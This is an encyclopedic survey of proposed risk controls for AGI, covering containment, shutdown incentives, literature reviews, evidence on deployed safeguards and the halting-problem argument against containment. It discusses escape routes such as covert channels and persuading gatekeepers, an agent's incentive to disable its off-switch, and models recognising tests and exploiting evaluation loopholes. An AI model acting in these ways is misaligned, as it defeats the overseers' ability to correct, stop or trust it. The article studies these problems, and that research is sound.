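# Risk controls proposed for artificial general intelligence and how far they have been tested

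## What risk controls are and which ones have been proposed for AGI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual tasks. A risk control is any measure meant to reduce the probability or severity of harm from an AI system. Since about 2010, researchers have proposed many risk controls for AGI, such as confining the system to a computer with no network connection, training it on human judgements of its answers, designing it not to resist shutdown, licensing its developers, and limiting the chips they can buy. Most of these began as theoretical proposals, when nobody had a system remotely like AGI to test them on. Some are now in daily use on commercial models.

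Mark Gubrud used the term "artificial general intelligence" in 1997, in a paper on nanotechnology and international security. Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, came up with it independently in 2001 while suggesting a title for a book by Ben Goertzel, according to *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), a proposal for testing AI systems against the range of human cognition.

Researchers still disagree about how capable a system must be to count as AGI. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a synthesis to which more than 100 experts contributed, requires human-level performance on "all or almost all cognitive tasks" and calls such a system hypothetical. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) uses a well-educated adult as the standard and measures how close a system comes on ten cognitive abilities, each worth 10%, with the kind of tests that psychologists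 give to people. Google DeepMind's Levels of AGI framework (2023) grades systems on how capable and how general they are, without setting a single threshold.

The disagreement became public in September 2026, when OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, announced that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, spoke of "the AGI era". AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man gave a definition, test or threshold. Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026) reports objections from Australian specialists.

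### Lowering the chance of harm and limiting its size

The word "control" comes from risk management, where it is very broad. The international standard ISO 31000, which the EU's railway agency quotes in ERA's *Control*, covers any process, policy, device or practice that maintains or modifies risk. A law can be a control in this sense, and so can a filter on a chatbot. A note to the definition adds that controls may not always have the intended effect, so a measure does not stop being a control because it fails. (AI researchers also use "control" for the ability to steer or halt a system, which is a narrower idea.)

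Article 3 of the EU's AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity. The simplest way to combine the two is to multiply them. If an accident has a 1% chance of injuring 10,000 people, the expected harm is 100 injuries, and a measure that halves either the probability or the number of people injured halves the risk.

Safety training is meant to make harmful acts less likely. Other controls are meant to limit the damage when something goes wrong. An operator can restrict a system's permissions so that a mistake damages one machine instead of a thousand, and a government can invest in what Bengio and colleagues call resilience, a society's ability to absorb shocks and recover from them. Many controls do both. For example, a sandbox, which cuts a system off from the internet or from most files, prevents some harms and reduces others.

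Reducing the severity of harm has a limit with AGI, because nobody recovers from extinction. A control against extinction has to prevent the event or stop it early. *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2015) uses "catastrophic" for serious global damage with ten million or more deaths, and "existential" for a threat of human extinction. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026), a report for the World Internet Conference, accordingly recommends putting precautions against widespread and irreversible harm in place before release: tests for dangerous abilities, capability thresholds fixed in advance, and a retained option to take over, roll back or shut down.

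Developers also stack controls, a strategy known as defence-in-depth. If three layers each fail one time in ten and their failures are independent, all three will fail together one time in a thousand. But a system capable enough to defeat one layer may well defeat the others for the same reason, and the chance of all three failing could then be close to one in ten.

### Three families of proposals

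The 2015 article is the journal version of a longer survey that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group in Berkeley, issued in 2013. The 2013 version had 82 pages and over 250 references. In *Responses to Catastrophic AGI Risk*, the blog post announcing it, Sotala called it the first comprehensive survey of the field.

Sotala and Yampolskiy see two routes to catastrophe. Society might hand over more and more decisions until it could no longer replace the systems making them. Or AGIs might suddenly become far more numerous or intelligent, through cheap spare hardware, faster chip design or software that improves itself. On either route, a powerful system could cause a catastrophe without malice, merely by being indifferent to human survival. Any proposal should therefore still work in a "hard takeoff", where an AGI gains effective control of the world within a few years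 or less. It also has to cover nearly all AGIs, because one team's precautions don't stop a careless team elsewhere from building a dangerous system.

The survey sorts the proposals by where the control acts: on society, on the system from outside, or on the system's design.

Society could control who may build AGI, how fast and under what rules. One proposal would set up review boards like those that oversee medical research at universities, with powers ranging from supervision to a complete ban. Another is a treaty requiring states to regulate or suspend a line of research if a body of experts finds reasonable cause for concern. Robin Hanson, an economist, would rather rely on law and trade to make it worthwhile for AGIs to respect human property. Anthony Berglas proposed stopping the production of more powerful processors and destroying existing ones, though he later told the two authors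 that he no longer thought this could work. They support regulation, but they worry that a country or company that cheats could gain an enormous advantage, and they note that nobody has drawn a clear legal line between AGI and ordinary software. They dismiss giving up AGI altogether because they know of no comparable general-purpose technology that humanity has abandoned for good.

External constraints limit what an AGI can reach without changing the system itself. The most basic is containment, or "boxing", which prevents the AGI from communicating without authorisation. Yampolskiy proposed asking a contained AGI only "safe questions", which a person could in principle answer unaided, such as which of two possible cancer treatments to try first. Operators could also watch the system in a virtual world before releasing it, or wipe its memory after each job. Stuart Armstrong suggested a chain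 of AI systems, each able to check one slightly more capable than itself, with people at the bottom, a precursor of what researchers now call scalable oversight. According to the survey, external constraints might buy time with less advanced systems but would be useless against truly superintelligent ones. A constrained system also earns less than an unconstrained one, so its owners have a continuing incentive to loosen the constraints.

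Constraints built into the design aim to make the system itself safe, or at least easier to manage. The survey includes Oracle AI, a system that may only answer questions, in this group, presumably because designers build in the restriction, but it could equally be classed as containment. With value learning, the AGI would infer what people want from evidence such as their behaviour instead of following a list of rules. Formal verification would require a mathematical proof, before the system changed its own code, that its goals would survive the change. "Motivational weaknesses" are deliberate quirks that make a system easier to manage, such as indifference to its own shutdown.

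Sotala and Yampolskiy conclude that many of the proposals "seem to suffer from serious problems, or seem to be of limited effectiveness". For the medium term, they see promise in containment, Oracle AI and motivational weaknesses, but they say these cannot stop other people from building unsafe systems. For the long term, they prefer value learning, with human-like architectures as a less reliable fallback, and they want formal verification alongside either. These conclusions are reasoned opinion, since Sotala and Yampolskiy had no AGI-like system to experiment on.

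Today's controls fit the three families fairly well. The first AI safety laws are a form of action by society, and so are frontier safety frameworks, the published policies in which developers tie precautions to levels of model capability. Bengio and colleagues count twelve companies that published or updated such a framework in 2025. Sandboxes, monitoring and output filters are outside constraints. Safety training is a design constraint. The survey called reinforcement learning (training by reward) unworkable as a route to safe AGI, but reinforcement learning from human feedback has since become a widely used way to shape how models behave. Its wide use does not answer the survey's objection that good behaviour under reward guarantees nothing outside the tested situations. The survey also predicted that the owners of question-answering systems would turn them into systems that act, and companies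 now sell agents that carry out tasks with software tools.

Pre-deployment evaluation becomes part of a risk control only when someone acts on the result, because a test alone does not change the risk. In 2025, several companies added safeguards to new models after their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.

### Six kinds of evidence

A control that sounds sensible may still fail, and people have tried to find out whether controls work in quite different ways. Each way can be illustrated with an off-switch.

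1. Argued for. Someone gives reasons why the control should work or fail. The mathematician I. J. Good warned in 1970 that a superhuman machine might find ways, social manipulation among them, to keep people from shutting it down. Arguments of this sort can expose a failure that nobody had thought of, but they do not give its frequency.

2. Proved within a formal model. A theorist describes the system as a mathematical agent and derives its behaviour. Suppose the agent assigns value *c* to carrying on and *s* to shutdown, expects people to press the switch with probability *p*, and would pay a cost *k* to disable it. Leaving the switch alone is worth (1 − *p*)*c* + *ps*, and disabling it is worth *c* − *k*. Disabling is therefore the better choice exactly when *p*(*c* − *s*) > *k*, and a designer who makes *s* equal to *c* removes the incentive. For that agent the result is certain. For a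 real machine it is only as good as the assumptions, and Sotala and Yampolskiy recall communication protocols with correct security proofs that attackers broke anyway, because the proofs did not describe the protocols as people actually ran them.

3. Modelled as a risk. An analyst lists the ways in which the switch could fail and attaches a probability to each. Say the operator notices the trouble too late in 10% of cases, the signal does not arrive in 2%, and a second copy is running elsewhere in 5%. If these failures are independent, the switch fails about 16% of the time. The figures here are invented, and an analyst of AGI has no failure records from which to take better ones.

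4. Judged by experts. Researchers ask specialists how far an off-switch would reduce the risk and report the spread of answers. People become reliable judges mainly where they learn quickly whether they were right. The survey makes this point about forecasts of when AGI will arrive, and it applies with much the same force to opinions about controls on it.

5. Tested on AI systems. An experimenter gives a working model a task, orders it to stop partway through, and counts the runs in which it does. Other researchers can repeat the test or change the wording of the order.

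6. Observed in use. An operator records what happens when somebody needs the switch on a deployed system: how long stopping took, whether every copy stopped, what damage had already occurred. Evidence of this kind depends on people reporting incidents, and Qiao and colleagues found relatively stable arrangements for sharing incidents and near misses in fewer than 30% of the 24 countries they assessed.

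The list is not a ranking. A sound proof that a certain type of switch cannot work would outweigh many successful trials, if its assumptions fit real machines. A control also doesn't have to pass through the kinds in order, since a company can start using one years before anyone tests it properly.

### Why tests on present systems are indirect evidence

The evidence on risk controls comes from experiments and field records involving existing systems, while the claims people care about concern AGI. As of late 2026, the leading AI systems carry out multi-step tasks with software tools and relatively little human intervention, and Qiao and colleagues report that some match or exceed human baselines on particular types of task. ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a system can work out the goals and workings of unfamiliar environments without instructions. According to the AGI Society, GPT-6 Astra scored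 62.7% on this test in the standard set-up and 99.9% with software that preserved its reasoning between requests.

If Brockman is right that Astra is AGI, then a test on Astra is a test on AGI, and the uncertainty is whether the results apply to Astra's successors. Under a stricter definition that Astra doesn't meet, it is uncertain whether the results apply to AGI at all. Either way, someone has to justify applying results from existing systems to more capable ones.

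The two Astra scores differ by 37 points because the surrounding software changed, while the model and the benchmark stayed the same. A control that works on a model in one set-up may therefore have to contain a considerably more capable system when a customer connects the same model to better tools.

A containment test can succeed because the barrier is sound or because the model cannot yet get past it, and the result looks the same in both cases. A failure is usually more informative, because if a current model gets past a barrier, a stronger one probably will too. For controls built into models, however, greater capability could help or hurt. A model that ignores a stop order because it misread the order might obey once it understands more.

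A test may also change the behaviour it is meant to measure. Sotala and Yampolskiy objected years ago that a system might behave correctly in tests but not elsewhere, because other situations differ from the tested ones. Test awareness, a model's recognition that it is or may be under test, strengthens this objection. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish test settings from real deployment and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed before release. A good test score alone therefore does not show whether a model behaves well in general or only when it recognises a test.

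Field records are informative about harms that happen often, such as fraud or faulty code, because the operator can count them. The operator has nothing to count for a catastrophe that has never happened. Years without one fit equally well with the view that the controls work and the view that no system so far could have caused one. Qiao and colleagues say the conditions that might trigger catastrophic risks are still not understood well enough, and Bengio and colleagues consider it unclear whether current safeguards will be effective enough for more capable systems.

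Experimenters can somewhat narrow the gap between tests on existing models and AGI by running the same test on successive models to see whether a control weakens as capability grows. They must still extrapolate the trend to models that don't exist yet.

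## What reviews of the literature say about testing

Counts from several reviews of the writing on AGI risk give a rough idea of how much of it is argument and how much is testing. *The risks associated with Artificial General Intelligence* (McLean, Read and colleagues, 2021) seems to be the only systematic review confined to AGI. "Systematic" means that the reviewers published their search terms and selection rules so that another team could repeat the search. Most of the six researchers work in human factors, a branch of safety science that studies people as parts of technical systems. They wanted to know how much formal science lay behind the many books, blogs and white papers on the subject.

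On 26 August 2020, the reviewers searched Scopus, Web of Science and the Association for Computing Machinery's database for English-language journal articles that paired a term such as "artificial general intelligence" or "strong AI" with one such as "safety", "risk" or "accident". They found 136 records, or 97 after removing duplicates. They kept 17 after screening titles and abstracts, and 11 after reading the full texts. They then found five more in the bibliographies of eligible articles. By these criteria, the peer-reviewed journal literature on AGI risk consisted of 16 articles.

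Eight of the 16 articles are philosophical discussions, on subjects from Oracle AI to the moral education of an AGI. Five use models, for example of the race to develop AGI, and one of these models draws on a little expert judgement. Two assess existing rules. One of these found critical shortcomings in the risk-management standard ISO 31000 when applied to AGI, and the other concluded that the United Nations needs stronger legal powers to deal with existential threats from AI. The last article is a survey of how people see the effects of AGI on 12 occupations, self-driving cars and smart homes. None of the 16 used an experiment on an AI system, or records from one in use, as its method.

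These figures need some care because McLean and colleagues were studying what the risks are. They recorded which controls each article recommended, but not whether anyone had tried them. Some of the recommendations are hardly controls; for example, the entry for one article is a view on how optimistic humanity should be about its long-term survival.

Only three articles described what the AGI would do. The reviewers regard this as a serious weakness, since most formal methods of risk assessment need at least some description of a system's tasks and goals. Testing needs one too, because an engineer can't say whether a barrier would hold an AGI without some idea of what it can do and what it is trying to achieve.

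The reviewers adopted Sotala and Yampolskiy's three families of control (societal measures, outside constraints and system design) and suggested that it may be necessary to combine them because each has so many limitations. Only one of the 16 articles, which presents Barrett and Baum's fault-tree model, covered all three families, including review boards, containment and safe goals. The other 15 could therefore provide little evidence on whether a control from one family makes up for the failure of another.

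### What a search of journals misses

McLean and colleagues excluded conference papers, preprints, books and earlier reviews. They also excluded articles that dealt only with AGI algorithms, engineering or architecture. These rules matter here because computer scientists normally publish new work at conferences, as the reviewers acknowledge. Both rules could have excluded a paper on an algorithm that accepts interruption.

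*AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018) describes work that was already available two years before the search. The survey itself would not have qualified either, because it is both a review and a conference paper. It covers theoretical work on agents that do not learn to prevent interruptions, and on agents that accept shutdown because they are unsure what people want. It also covers experiments and the formal verification of small neural networks, with 300 nodes in eight layers.

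In one set of experiments, people compared short video clips of an agent's behaviour, and the agent learned its goal from their choices. This was an early form of the training on human judgements that companies now use for chatbots. A related method needed only 15 minutes of human feedback to teach an agent the Atari game Bowling.

Another experiment comes closer to an ordinary test of a risk control. An agent that learns by trial and error makes on the order of a million catastrophic mistakes during training, such as jumping off a cliff in a game. William Saunders and colleagues had a person label examples of dangerous actions and trained a neural network to recognise them. The network then overrode the agent whenever it classified an action as too dangerous. This prevented every catastrophe in simple settings and a significant fraction in more complex ones. A similar detector, trained automatically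 on the agent's own catastrophes, reduced the number of catastrophes but did not eliminate them.

Unlike the 16 journal articles, this experiment defines a failure and counts how often it happens with the control in place. The result is not very reassuring for AGI, though, because the protection weakened as the setting became more complex.

Including conference papers would still have missed some of this work, because much of it hardly mentions AGI. Everitt and colleagues describe how several research groups turned "lofty" AGI problems into concrete machine learning problems, such as how to explore without making fatal mistakes. They write that the connection to AGI "has all but vanished" in the agenda of one group, at Berkeley. A search for "artificial general intelligence" would probably miss such work even when it bears directly on a proposed control.

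The 2021 review therefore understates how much testing there was, but that doesn't mean the technical literature had settled much. Everitt and colleagues collected references for newcomers without explaining how they chose them or grading the evidence. The experiments they cite mostly involve game-playing agents and other narrow systems. They also remark that public policy on AGI could be said not to exist, so there were no societal controls to observe.

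Nobody appears to have repeated the literature search on AGI since 2020. Reviewers have moved on to language models, the systems behind chatbots, and to agents built on them. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) covers 38 studies from 2022 to 2026 on specifying, verifying and enforcing what such agents may do, and applies GRADE, a scale that medical researchers use to rate how certain a body of evidence is. It includes more than twice as many studies as McLean and colleagues found, on a much narrower subject. The narrower focus leaves out older technical work; the reviewers set aside nine records because they dealt with classical AI planning and involved no language model.

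### Long lists of measures

*Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (Saeri, Lloyd George and colleagues, 2025) extracted 831 proposed measures from 13 widely discussed documents published by governments, standards bodies and research organisations from 2023 to 2025. The team, based mainly at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the University of Queensland, sorted the measures into four categories and 23 subcategories.

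| Category | Measures | Share | Most frequent subcategory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operational process | 295 | 36% | Testing and auditing (127) |
| Governance and oversight | 248 | 30% | Risk management (125) |
| Transparency and accountability | 171 | 21% | Risk disclosure (44) |
| Technical and security | 101 | 12% | Model safety engineering (38) |
| Not classified | 16 | 2% | |

Testing and auditing is the most frequent subcategory, with 127 entries, and 12 of the 13 documents recommend it. These entries recommend testing AI systems and the organisations that run them, so they are not evidence that the other 704 measures have been tested.

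Only nine measures, or about 1%, concern model alignment, meaning technical methods for making a system follow human values and intentions. Much of the research that Everitt and colleagues surveyed falls into this category. The difference is probably due to readership, since the 13 documents mostly tell organisations how to manage AI and so contain many procedures, while researchers write about algorithms.

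The totals also depend on how finely a document divides its advice. The US standards agency's profile for generative AI supplied 203 measures and a British government paper 170, together 45% of the list. A proposed California law supplied ten. Saeri and colleagues warn that how often a measure appears does not necessarily reflect its importance or how many organisations have adopted it. They chose the documents by judgement, without a systematic search, and did not evaluate how effective or costly any measure is, or how measures interact.

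Only seven of the 13 documents explicitly link their measures to particular risks. Without that link, a tester doesn't know which harm a measure is supposed to make less common.

The taxonomy also leaves out how mature each measure is, a gap noted in *Systemization of Knowledge (SoK): Human-Centered AI Safety for Youth* (2026). This review covers children and young people, not AGI, but its method would suit AGI controls well. The reviewers recorded whether each countermeasure had been proposed, built, or evaluated. They also separated evaluations of a component's accuracy from evaluations of protection against harm. For example, they cite a 2025 study in which the best moderation system missed roughly one in three risky conversations between young people and chatbots. That figure measures the filter's accuracy, and it is much harder to find out whether installing the filter reduces harm to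 young people. No comparable inventory of AGI controls seems to exist.

### Whether safeguards work in practice

The International AI Safety Report of February 2026, by Bengio and colleagues, is the broadest assessment of controls now in use. It concludes that evidence on how well risk management works in the real world "remains limited", largely because of a lack of incident reporting and monitoring. It also describes an "evaluation gap", meaning that a model's results in tests before release do not reliably predict how useful or risky it will be afterwards.

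The experts judge individual safeguards more favourably, with reservations about each. They call filters on a model's inputs and outputs very effective at reducing accidental harm and misuse, though the filters need extra computing power and remain somewhat vulnerable to attack. Sandboxing limits the damage an agent can do, but also the jobs it can carry out. Human approval is essential in some safety-critical uses, but people tend to trust machines too much and often can't keep up with them. Nearly all leading developers train their models to resist attempts at misuse, while mathematical verification and methods for reading a model's internal workings are little used in products. The experts found little concrete evidence that society-wide resilience measures, such as media literacy programmes, are effective against AI-related harms.

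A filter can be "very effective" even when there is little evidence of how well it works in the real world. A laboratory can measure how many harmful requests a filter blocks, but measuring how much harm it prevents requires knowing how many of the blocked requests would have led to harm, and whether the people who made them succeeded by other means.

Three months earlier, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) had dealt with safeguards in particular in *Second Key Update*. They judged the overall effectiveness of current measures uncertain and reported significant disagreement about whether those measures are sufficient. Developers' own figures showed some progress against one common type of attack, but attackers allowed ten attempts still succeeded about half the time. They attributed the uncertainty to a shortage of shared metrics and to how quickly models, safeguards and attacks all change,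 which makes it hard for researchers to evaluate a safeguard under realistic conditions and gather systematic data on it.

The lack of common measures still hampered reviewers in mid-2026. Medical reviewers can often combine many trials of a drug into one estimate of its effect. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a systematic review of safety evaluation for language models covering work up to June 2026, offers no such estimate. The studies it reviewed used different benchmarks, assumed different threats and scored results differently, so an average would have meant little.

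Bengio and colleagues cite an OECD analysis of 20 organisations that report on their AI risk management under a G7 scheme. Most combined numerical measures with expert judgement, but few systematically checked whether their documented controls matched real-world outcomes. Other studies found that even leading firms often lack a system for connecting incidents to their safety documentation. Without one, a firm could have a useful record of failures and still not learn which control had failed.

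Lee, He and colleagues (2026), in *The Perils of Agency*, interviewed 35 IBM developers from different product teams, all working on AI agents for uses such as customer support and information technology. Each developer chose a risk that their team had tried to reduce and drew a "bow-tie" diagram of it, with the risk in the middle, its causes on one side and its consequences on the other. The developers added the controls meant to block each cause or soften each consequence.

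Fourteen developers described checks on whether an agent had done its task correctly, often using a second model. Eleven described filters on the data going into or out of the agent, and seven described limits on its autonomy, such as asking a person to approve its actions. But Lee and colleagues conclude that the developers lacked reliable ways to tell whether these controls worked once a product was in use. Ten reported trouble assessing the risks in the first place. One of them, who worked on a legal and compliance agent, saw "almost no way to say that this is correct, this is incorrect". Thirteen said that mature controls did not exist yet. Seventeen worried that their controls behaved inconsistently, since many of these run on language models and are unpredictable for the same reason as the agent. One developer said that such a control adds "another point of failure".

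The developers talked mostly about ordinary product risks, such as leaked personal data or an agent that searched for a root folder to delete. Each count is the number of developers who raised a point in an open conversation, so the 18 who did not mention inconsistent controls were not necessarily satisfied with theirs. All 35 worked for one company, and other firms may have better methods. But Lee and colleagues recruited only people experienced in reducing risks in agents, who were probably more alert to the problem than most.

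## Containment: arguments and an impossibility proof

Computer scientists worked on containment decades before anyone applied it to AGI. In 1973, Butler Lampson posed the confinement problem of how to run an untrusted program so that it can pass information only to the person who called it. Yampolskiy's *The AI containment problem* summarises Lampson's analysis. "Legitimate" channels, such as a text terminal, are provided by designers for communication. "Covert" channels are side effects of a running program that nobody intended to carry information. The supervisor has to control both kinds of channel and confine any other untrusted program that the confined program calls.

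Lampson had in mind ordinary services that might leak a customer's data. A confined AGI might itself look for a way out, and might be better at finding one than the people who built the container.

### What the proposals restrict

*Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) examines how operators might control an Oracle AI. The basic restriction is that the system can only give answers, with no robots to direct and no network to send commands over.

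Armstrong and colleagues consider further controls, each resting on an assumption. Operators could reset the system after every run, which assumes that it has left nothing behind for the next run to use. They could include questions whose answers they already know, which assumes that the system can't tell these from real ones. Or they could put the same question to several different AGIs and compare the answers, which assumes that the AGIs won't all give the same false answer. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that an Oracle AI might be safer than an unrestricted AI but could still be dangerous.

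In *Leakproofing the singularity*, Yampolskiy (2012) proposes that a confined AGI should exchange no information with the outside world, over either type of channel, without authorisation. Possible arrangements range from free conversation to complete silence. Yampolskiy recommends a middle level limited to "safe questions", which a person could answer unaided and which experts would review first. Simple programs with no power to release the system would handle supervision and maintenance, so people would have little direct contact with it.

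This protocol depends on the operators finding every covert channel, the experts recognising which questions are safe, and simple programs being harder to manipulate than people. Yampolskiy thought the question format was verifiably secure against leaks even if the AGI knew the rules. But he hoped only that confinement "might delay" harm, and thought it unlikely to hold in the long term.

Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy (2016), in *The AGI Containment Problem*, wanted a container for testing. Careful developers will test an AGI before they use it, and with a system of human-level intelligence or above, the test itself may be dangerous. They list six requirements:

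- Researchers can reset the environment to a known state, and nothing under the AGI's control survives the reset.
- The AGI can work on puzzles and games and talk to people, without any uncontrolled channel to the outside.
- Researchers can collect test results that the AGI cannot alter.
- Researchers control the release of everything the AGI produces.
- The container does not get in the way of research or normal use.
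- The container is reliable enough to justify the risk of running the AGI at all.

The design requires trust in the hardware, the software and the staff, but not in the AGI's motives. Babcock and colleagues believed developers could build such containers in layers.

Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) describes "stunting", which means running an AI on inferior hardware or giving it inferior data, and "tripwires", which automatically shut the system down if it becomes too dangerous. Both assume that designers can recognise how much capability is too much.

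How strict a container must be depends on how capable the AGI inside it is. In *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* (2017), the same three researchers point out that earlier work had generally assumed a superintelligent AGI that could use any exploit that seems possible in theory. For such a system, they would accept only "heavy" containment, which researchers have strong theoretical reason to believe the AGI cannot get round. One example is placing the data centre somewhere very inaccessible. Heavy containment greatly reduces the AGI's performance and usefulness. "Light" containment probably wouldn't stop a superintelligence but could reduce the risk from less capable AGIs, and "medium" containment lies in between.

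These containment proposals are still mostly lists of what a container should do. *Stovepiping and Malicious Software* (2018), a critical review of the field, concluded that the language for describing AGI and its containment was not developed enough for practical use.

### Influence through answers

The main objection to containment is that a useful system has to influence people. The philosopher David Chalmers, whose idea of a "leakproof" singularity prompted Yampolskiy's article, observed that even watching a simulated world lets some information out. An Oracle AI with no covert channels would still affect the world through its answers, because people act on them. If it were knowledgeable and skilful enough, it might persuade its operators to give it more control.

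There is little direct evidence on how serious this problem would be. *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) cites a role-playing experiment, described in 2002 by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, in which he played a boxed AI and persuaded a human gatekeeper to let him out. Yampolskiy called the experiments unscientific and said their purpose was to show that confinement is impossible. A conversation between two people can show that a gatekeeper may give in, but not how persuasive an AGI would be.

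Defenders of containment reply that operators can restrict the format of the answers. Ten yes-or-no answers can form only 2¹⁰ = 1,024 sequences, and a team could consider in advance what it would do after each one. A 1,000-character reply using an alphabet of 30 symbols can take about 10¹⁴⁷⁷ forms, which is too many to review beforehand.

Yampolskiy's cancer example shows that the narrow format limits a system's benefit as much as its harm. Scientists have two possible cures, equally likely to work, and each would take about three years to develop and test. If they try the wrong one first, the cure arrives three years late, so choosing by coin toss delays it by a year and a half on average. Advice from a truthful system would remove that delay, while advice from a hostile one would increase it to three years.

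The calculation also assumes that both projects are safe to pursue and that the scientists have already thought of the right cure. A system that can only pick one of two options can't suggest a third that nobody had considered, which is presumably what people would most want from a superintelligence. Even if each question is safe, a long series of them may not be, because the answers may have a combined effect that no reviewer foresaw.

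In slides on containment, Babcock describes allowing only a few multiple-choice questions as the strictest possible policy and lists it among the "expensive strategies". Babcock and colleagues likewise thought it would severely reduce an AGI's usefulness. Babcock also suggests less drastic rules in the slides. Information the AGI controls only indirectly is safer to look at than text it has composed. An output the AGI optimised for a known purpose other than persuasion is safer than one whose purpose is unknown. Showing a result to developers is much less risky than publishing it. These rules seem sensible and reduce the AGI's influence, but unlike the yes-or-no format, they don't set a limit that anyone could calculate.

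### The halting-problem argument

Alfonseca and colleagues asked whether anyone could ever be certain that a superintelligence was safe to run. They answered with a proof based on the halting problem, the task of predicting whether a program will stop or run forever.

Alan Turing and Alonzo Church showed independently in 1936 that no procedure can predict, for every program and every input, whether the program will stop. A common version of the argument supposes that a perfect predictor exists. Someone could then write a program called Contrary, which takes the text of any program, uses the predictor to check whether that program stops when given its own text, and does the opposite. When Contrary is given its own text, it runs forever if the prediction is that it will stop, and it stops if the prediction is that it will run forever. The predictor is wrong either way, so it cannot be perfect.

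The proof about harm has four steps.

1. Suppose that a perfect harm-checker exists. Given any program R and input D, Harm(R, D) always finishes and correctly reports whether running R on D would harm people.
2. Take any program T and any input I, and write a new program, HaltHarm. It first runs T on I. If T ever finishes, HaltHarm then carries out a harmful action. T cannot hurt anyone itself, because the proof treats it as a computation isolated from the world.
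3. HaltHarm therefore harms people if T stops, and only then. In symbols, Harm(HaltHarm, (T, I)) is true exactly when T(I) halts.
4. The harm-checker's verdict on HaltHarm thus reveals whether T stops. Since T and I could be anything, the harm-checker solves the halting problem, which is impossible. No perfect harm-checker exists.

For example, let T go through the even numbers from 4 upwards and stop at the first one that is not the sum of two primes. To determine whether HaltHarm is dangerous, the checker would have to settle Goldbach's conjecture that no such number exists. The checker can't just run the program and wait, because T never stops if the conjecture is true.

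Alfonseca and colleagues then assume that a superintelligence can run any computer program on any input and has at least one harmful action available. They call such a machine containable if some control strategy stops it whenever there is reason to predict harm and lets it act otherwise. That strategy would need the perfect harm-checker, so they conclude that no algorithm can solve the containment problem.

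The mathematics is sound. In 1953, Henry Gordon Rice proved a more general theorem: no procedure can decide, for every program, whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. *A Constructive Proof of Rice's Theorem and the Halting Problem* (2026) derives both results in Rocq, software that checks each logical step of a proof. It starts from the established result that no procedure can decide, for every polynomial equation, whether it has whole-number solutions.

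### What the proof rules out

The proof rules out a checker that can take any program as input, always finishes and is never wrong, but it allows one that never approves a harmful program and wrongly rejects some harmless ones. A checker that rejected every program would never let a harmful one through, though it would be useless. A more practical one could approve only the programs it could prove safe and reject the rest.

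Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledge part of this. They write that computer scientists have made progress on similar problems by accepting approximate solutions, and that the best case for containment is an "arbitrarily small, yet positive, error rate". This passage is not in the 2016 preprint, *Superintelligence cannot be contained*. In the preprint's abstract they called containment impossible, whereas in the 2021 abstract they called "total containment" impossible. The qualification matters a good deal because engineers don't promise a zero error rate for bridges or aircraft either. The theorem includes no estimate of how likely a container is to fail.

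The proof is also about predicting what a program will do, whereas most of the containment proposals limit what it can do. HaltHarm is dangerous only because a harmful action is available to it. An operator can contain it by removing that action, without knowing whether T stops. The proof relies on such a barrier in its second step, where T is harmless because it is isolated. For a real AGI, though, nobody can list every harmful action to remove, since even answering a question may do harm. The theorem therefore neither strengthens nor weakens the objection about influence.

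The argument hardly depends on intelligence. Many simple programming languages can express any computation, so the theorem applies to phone apps as well. Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledge this, noting that people run billions of programs without a formal guarantee of safety and are confident, for practical purposes, that none will start a nuclear war. They doubt that the same confidence would be justified with a superintelligence. That doubt is reasonable, but it is based on what such a system might be able and inclined to do, not on computability theory.

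Publicity for the article claimed more than the theorem proves. The Max Planck Society's *We wouldn't be able to control superintelligent machines* correctly explains that no single algorithm can determine whether an AI would harm the world, but its headline claims much more. Alfonseca told Yuan (2021), a reporter for the technology site Synced, that full control of AGI would also be impossible, and asked whether anyone can control a human being in all circumstances. He added that AGI might never arrive, in which case the theorem would be "just a theoretical exercise".

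### Replies about particular systems

The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at the University of Cambridge replied within weeks. Its *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) accepts the theorem but objects that developers need to check particular programs, not every possible program. Pythagoras' theorem has a proof even though no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement. Similarly, engineers have formally verified an operating system even though no method can verify all software.

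The article's example of a hard problem supports this reply. A busy beaver is a program for a very simple computer that writes as many symbols as possible before stopping, given a fixed number of internal states. No algorithm can recognise busy beavers in general. Alfonseca and colleagues reported that the answers were known only for machines with fewer than five states, and that about 40 five-state machines remained unresolved. They argued that a superintelligence would be harder still to check. In 2024, an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge settled the five-state case with a computer-checked proof. The five-state busy beaver stops after 47,176,870 steps. The general problem remains undecidable, and even this small case took decades to settle, so the example also shows how much work a particular proof can require.

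Alfonseca and colleagues had already argued that formal verification works only for highly restricted programs, such as those for scheduling trains, and that a machine meant to help with epidemics or climate change can't be so restricted. CSER answers that developers could design an AGI not to execute arbitrary programs, since the problems people want solved are not arbitrary. A person with pencil and paper can also carry out any computation, but has reasons to choose some over others.

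This answer is right about what is possible in principle, but it is less reassuring in practice. AI agents are useful partly because they can write and run new code, so a developer who forbids this makes them less useful. CSER also concedes that a complex program may be unpredictable in practice even when no theorem rules out predicting its behavior.

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, agree that nobody can verify an arbitrary AI and propose building systems that are easier to verify. Developers would start from components with proven properties and combine them only in ways that preserve those properties. They would also guarantee that the system always halts.

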